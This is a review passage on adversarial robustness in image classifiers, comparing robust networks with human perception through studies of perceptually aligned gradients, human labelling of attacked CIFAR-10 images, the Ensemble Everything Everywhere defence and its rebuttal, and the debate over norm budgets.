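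Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, instead of during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this mostly on small vision-language models. The extra compute helped against attacks if training had already prepared the model to apply its instructions to attacked inputs. The paper therefore treats extra compute at this stage as an addition to robust training, and it cites work in which longer reasoning made models easier to attack.

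## Comparing robust networks with human perception, 2018–2026

A robustness score is valid only if the attack leaves the true class unchanged, and the true class of a photograph is the one people see in it. Researchers had mostly assumed that small adversarial changes do not affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

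### Fooling people at a glance

Nobody can compute the gradients of a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on attacks transferring from neural networks to people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because changes that fool many models are more likely to fool another. They also added a layer to the front of each network to blur the image towards its edges, as the eye does. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels, eight times the usual ImageNet budget. People could see these changes but generally still recognised the original object if they had enough time.

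Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. Participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. They made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones, but any added noise might have that effect. The researchers therefore tested the same perturbations turned upside down, a change that left them with little effect on the networks. Most people did worse with the perturbation the right way up: 22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables. The difference in average accuracy was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes.

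In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbations carried some information about the target class.

Elsayed and colleagues argued that they had fooled people rather than changed the images' true class, because people with unlimited time still gave the original label. They did not establish why time helps. The brain's feedback connections, which these networks lack, may make people more robust, or attacks made on networks without feedback may not transfer to a brain that has time to use it. All seven researchers later co-wrote a follow-up, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

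Other researchers disagreed about how much people and ordinary networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict how a machine would label adversarial images, even ones that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement, which they attributed to educated guesses based on colour and the few answers available. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

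### Gradients that look meaningful

The evidence for a resemblance is stronger for robust networks. Tsipras and colleagues, who proved in 2018 that accuracy and robustness can conflict, also displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture. It looks like noise for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one it highlights edges and other parts of the object that people would consider relevant. Attacks allowed to make large changes to a picture produce a noisy version of it when the target is an ordinary network, but often produce something like a picture of another class when the target is robust.

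Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Tsipras and colleagues argued that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same effect without adversarial training, in networks made robust by randomized smoothing (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019). With little smoothing noise, the attack scattered features of the target class across the image, and with more noise it tended to produce a single object.

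Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered an explanation for why robust networks' gradients align with human perception. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, so some small changes to a photograph keep it realistic, while most add something like static. Suppose a class score has a slope of 3 in one realistic direction and 1 in one unrealistic direction. The unrealistic direction then accounts for a tenth of the gradient's squared length (1 out of 9 + 1) and a tenth of the score's variance under small random noise. Srinivas and colleagues proved that these two shares are always equal for small enough noise. A network much less sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones must therefore have gradients that look like realistic changes. They also found that too much robustness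 makes the gradients less aligned again.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse, whether aligned gradients make a network robust. They trained networks on clean images only, with an extra penalty if the gradient for a class pointed away from a meaningful direction. They took these directions from a diffusion model or, more simply, from the difference between the image and an example of the target class. The networks became substantially more robust than ordinary ones. Adding the penalty to TRADES raised its robust accuracy by up to 5.25 points.

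The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims about alignment with human perception rested mostly on researchers looking at pictures, not on experiments with people.

### Changes that alter what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs with PGD, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then had unlimited time to choose among nine animal classes.

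Gaziv and colleagues focused on ℓ2 budgets of up to 30, at which random noise does not stop people from recognising objects. Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of length 30 made with a robust network led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target class within the same budget had no effect on people's choices.

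The effect was similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on a very brief glimpse. Gaziv and colleagues did not test unlimited viewing times.

A change of 30 in the ℓ2 norm is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. But spread evenly over the picture, it alters every value by about 20 grey levels, and it is about five times as large in the ℓ2 norm as the largest change allowed by the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The experiment therefore does not show that standard attacks on ImageNet change what people see. People also needed changes about twice as large as a robust network did to make errors at the same rate.

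### People on the images that fool the best network

Bartoldson and colleagues studied this problem within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best network classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified, rated their confidence in each answer as high or low, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

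The three people were right on about 1,675 of the attacked images on average, or 64%, and GPT-4 on 1,160, or 44%. To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that all four would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly:

people: (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4: (7,371 + 1,160) / 10,000 = 85.31%

They then separated valid images from invalid ones, which no longer show their original class clearly. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. They called 39% of the invalid images deceptive, because most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to

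7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%.

The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The assumption about the other 7,371 images is also generous. If people mislabelled 5% of them, their average accuracy would fall from 90.46% to 86.8%. The close match with the ceiling of about 90% that the scaling law predicts may therefore be a coincidence.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the clean images wrong. Some of the "invalid" images may have been hard to recognise from the start. But the rule for validity is lenient, since one confident correct answer outweighs two wrong ones.

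Deceptive images are good evidence that perturbations within an 8/255 budget sometimes change what people see. This complicates the finding by Yang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 images with different labels lie far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. Such a classifier would have to keep labeling some altered pictures "horse" even when people see another animal in them.

### A defence modelled on human vision

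If robust networks process images a little more like people do, designing a network to process them that way might make it robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a defence on this idea in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret.

Their network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. The shifts imitate the eye's constant small movements. The network also makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the earlier layers' predictions unchanged.

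A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions in a way that limits the influence of any one overconfident layer. Suppose two layers give scores of 2 and 3 for "dog" and 1 and 2 for "car", while a fooled layer gives 0 for "dog" and 20 for "car". Averaging would pick "car" by a wide margin. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −20 for "dog" and −1, −1 and 0 for "car". It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here, and takes the median for each class. "Dog" wins by 0 to −1.

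Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, exceeding the records at the time. Attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class, which seemed to rule out gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. They trained the defence with its published code and attacked it at 8/255. Each of the table's last three rows adds to the attack in the row above.

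| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax and the random changes to the image both made the gradients less useful, and known techniques overcame both. The test used only 100 images per dataset, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

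The first version of this attack also had an error. It ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so changes could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack. Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, still well below the 42.66% of Zekai Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

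The defence shows that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful perturbations were easy to interpret, such as those that added dog-like features to a cat.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the opposite inference, from robustness to human-like judgement. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and created images on which pairs of them disagree, so that one network classifies an image as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. To make each image, they searched the inputs of an image generator until each network assigned a high probability to its intended class. The resulting 1,008 images contain object-like shapes but do not always look natural. Sixty people chose between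 the two classes, with ten judging each image.

People mostly agreed with one another. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people about 86% of the time. Each network matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. When people were certain of their answers, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%.

The two networks being compared always disagree, so every answer matches exactly one of them, and the four networks' percentages must average 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated a network that shares people's judgements and found that it would have scored over 85%, well above any of the four.

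This restriction does not apply to Reznik and colleagues' results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not detectably agree with people more, although a sample of 17 could reveal only a strong relationship. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because they designed these images to make robust networks disagree with one another.

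The study did not include ordinary networks, but other work suggests that they match human perception less closely than robust networks do. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people sorted images into twelve classes. The images had been altered in ways that a network treats as equivalent to the original. People's answers correlated significantly with network behaviour for every robust network tested but for only some of the ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which images designed with adversarially trained networks controlled neural responses more strongly than those designed with ordinary ones.

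These findings are compatible because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near natural photographs, where it removes some of the sensitivities that people lack. It does not directly constrain the boundaries between classes further away, where Reznik and colleagues looked. They suggest that classifiers which model what each class looks like might come closer to human judgement, but nobody has tested this on ImageNet with images of this kind.

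### The dispute over norm budgets

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that a norm budget leaves out most of what real attackers do. A second objection, based on the human studies, is that it also allows changes it should exclude. Fort argues that benchmarks wrongly count an attack as successful if it changes the picture's meaning for people too. The evidence was an informal demonstration at a lecture in November 2024, where the audience saw two images attacked within a budget of 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the network had. Two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images support the same conclusion.

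Critics have proposed several changes. Bartoldson and colleagues would remove invalid images from the benchmark and eventually design attacks that produce only valid ones. Fort would check whether a perturbation has altered the features people use before counting it as a failure. Reznik and colleagues would keep robustness as it is and measure agreement with people in separate experiments.

The main argument for norms is that nobody has a workable replacement. Ganz and colleagues write that the ideal threat model would contain every change that leaves a person's answer the same, but that this set cannot be defined rigorously, so researchers use norms as a simple stand-in. Tsipras and colleagues treat norm limits as a standard benchmark and say that the right set of changes depends on the application. Interval bounds, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing also need a mathematically defined set of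 changes, which "whatever people would not notice" does not provide.

Filtering the images has practical problems too. The 727 invalid images came from an attack on one network, and attacking another network produces different images, so people would have to judge a new set for each network. The filter also favours the network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested, because they looked for invalid images only among its errors, and removing errors can only raise its score.

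The flaw in the budget currently explains only a minority of the failures on CIFAR-10. Invalid images account for 727 of the best network's 2,629 errors, or 28%. The other 1,902 errors are on images that passed the validity test, and they amount to about a fifth of all the images that passed. The problem will matter more as networks improve, because invalid images will make up a growing share of the remaining errors. A higher score may then mean that a network has learned to give the original label to pictures in which people see something else.
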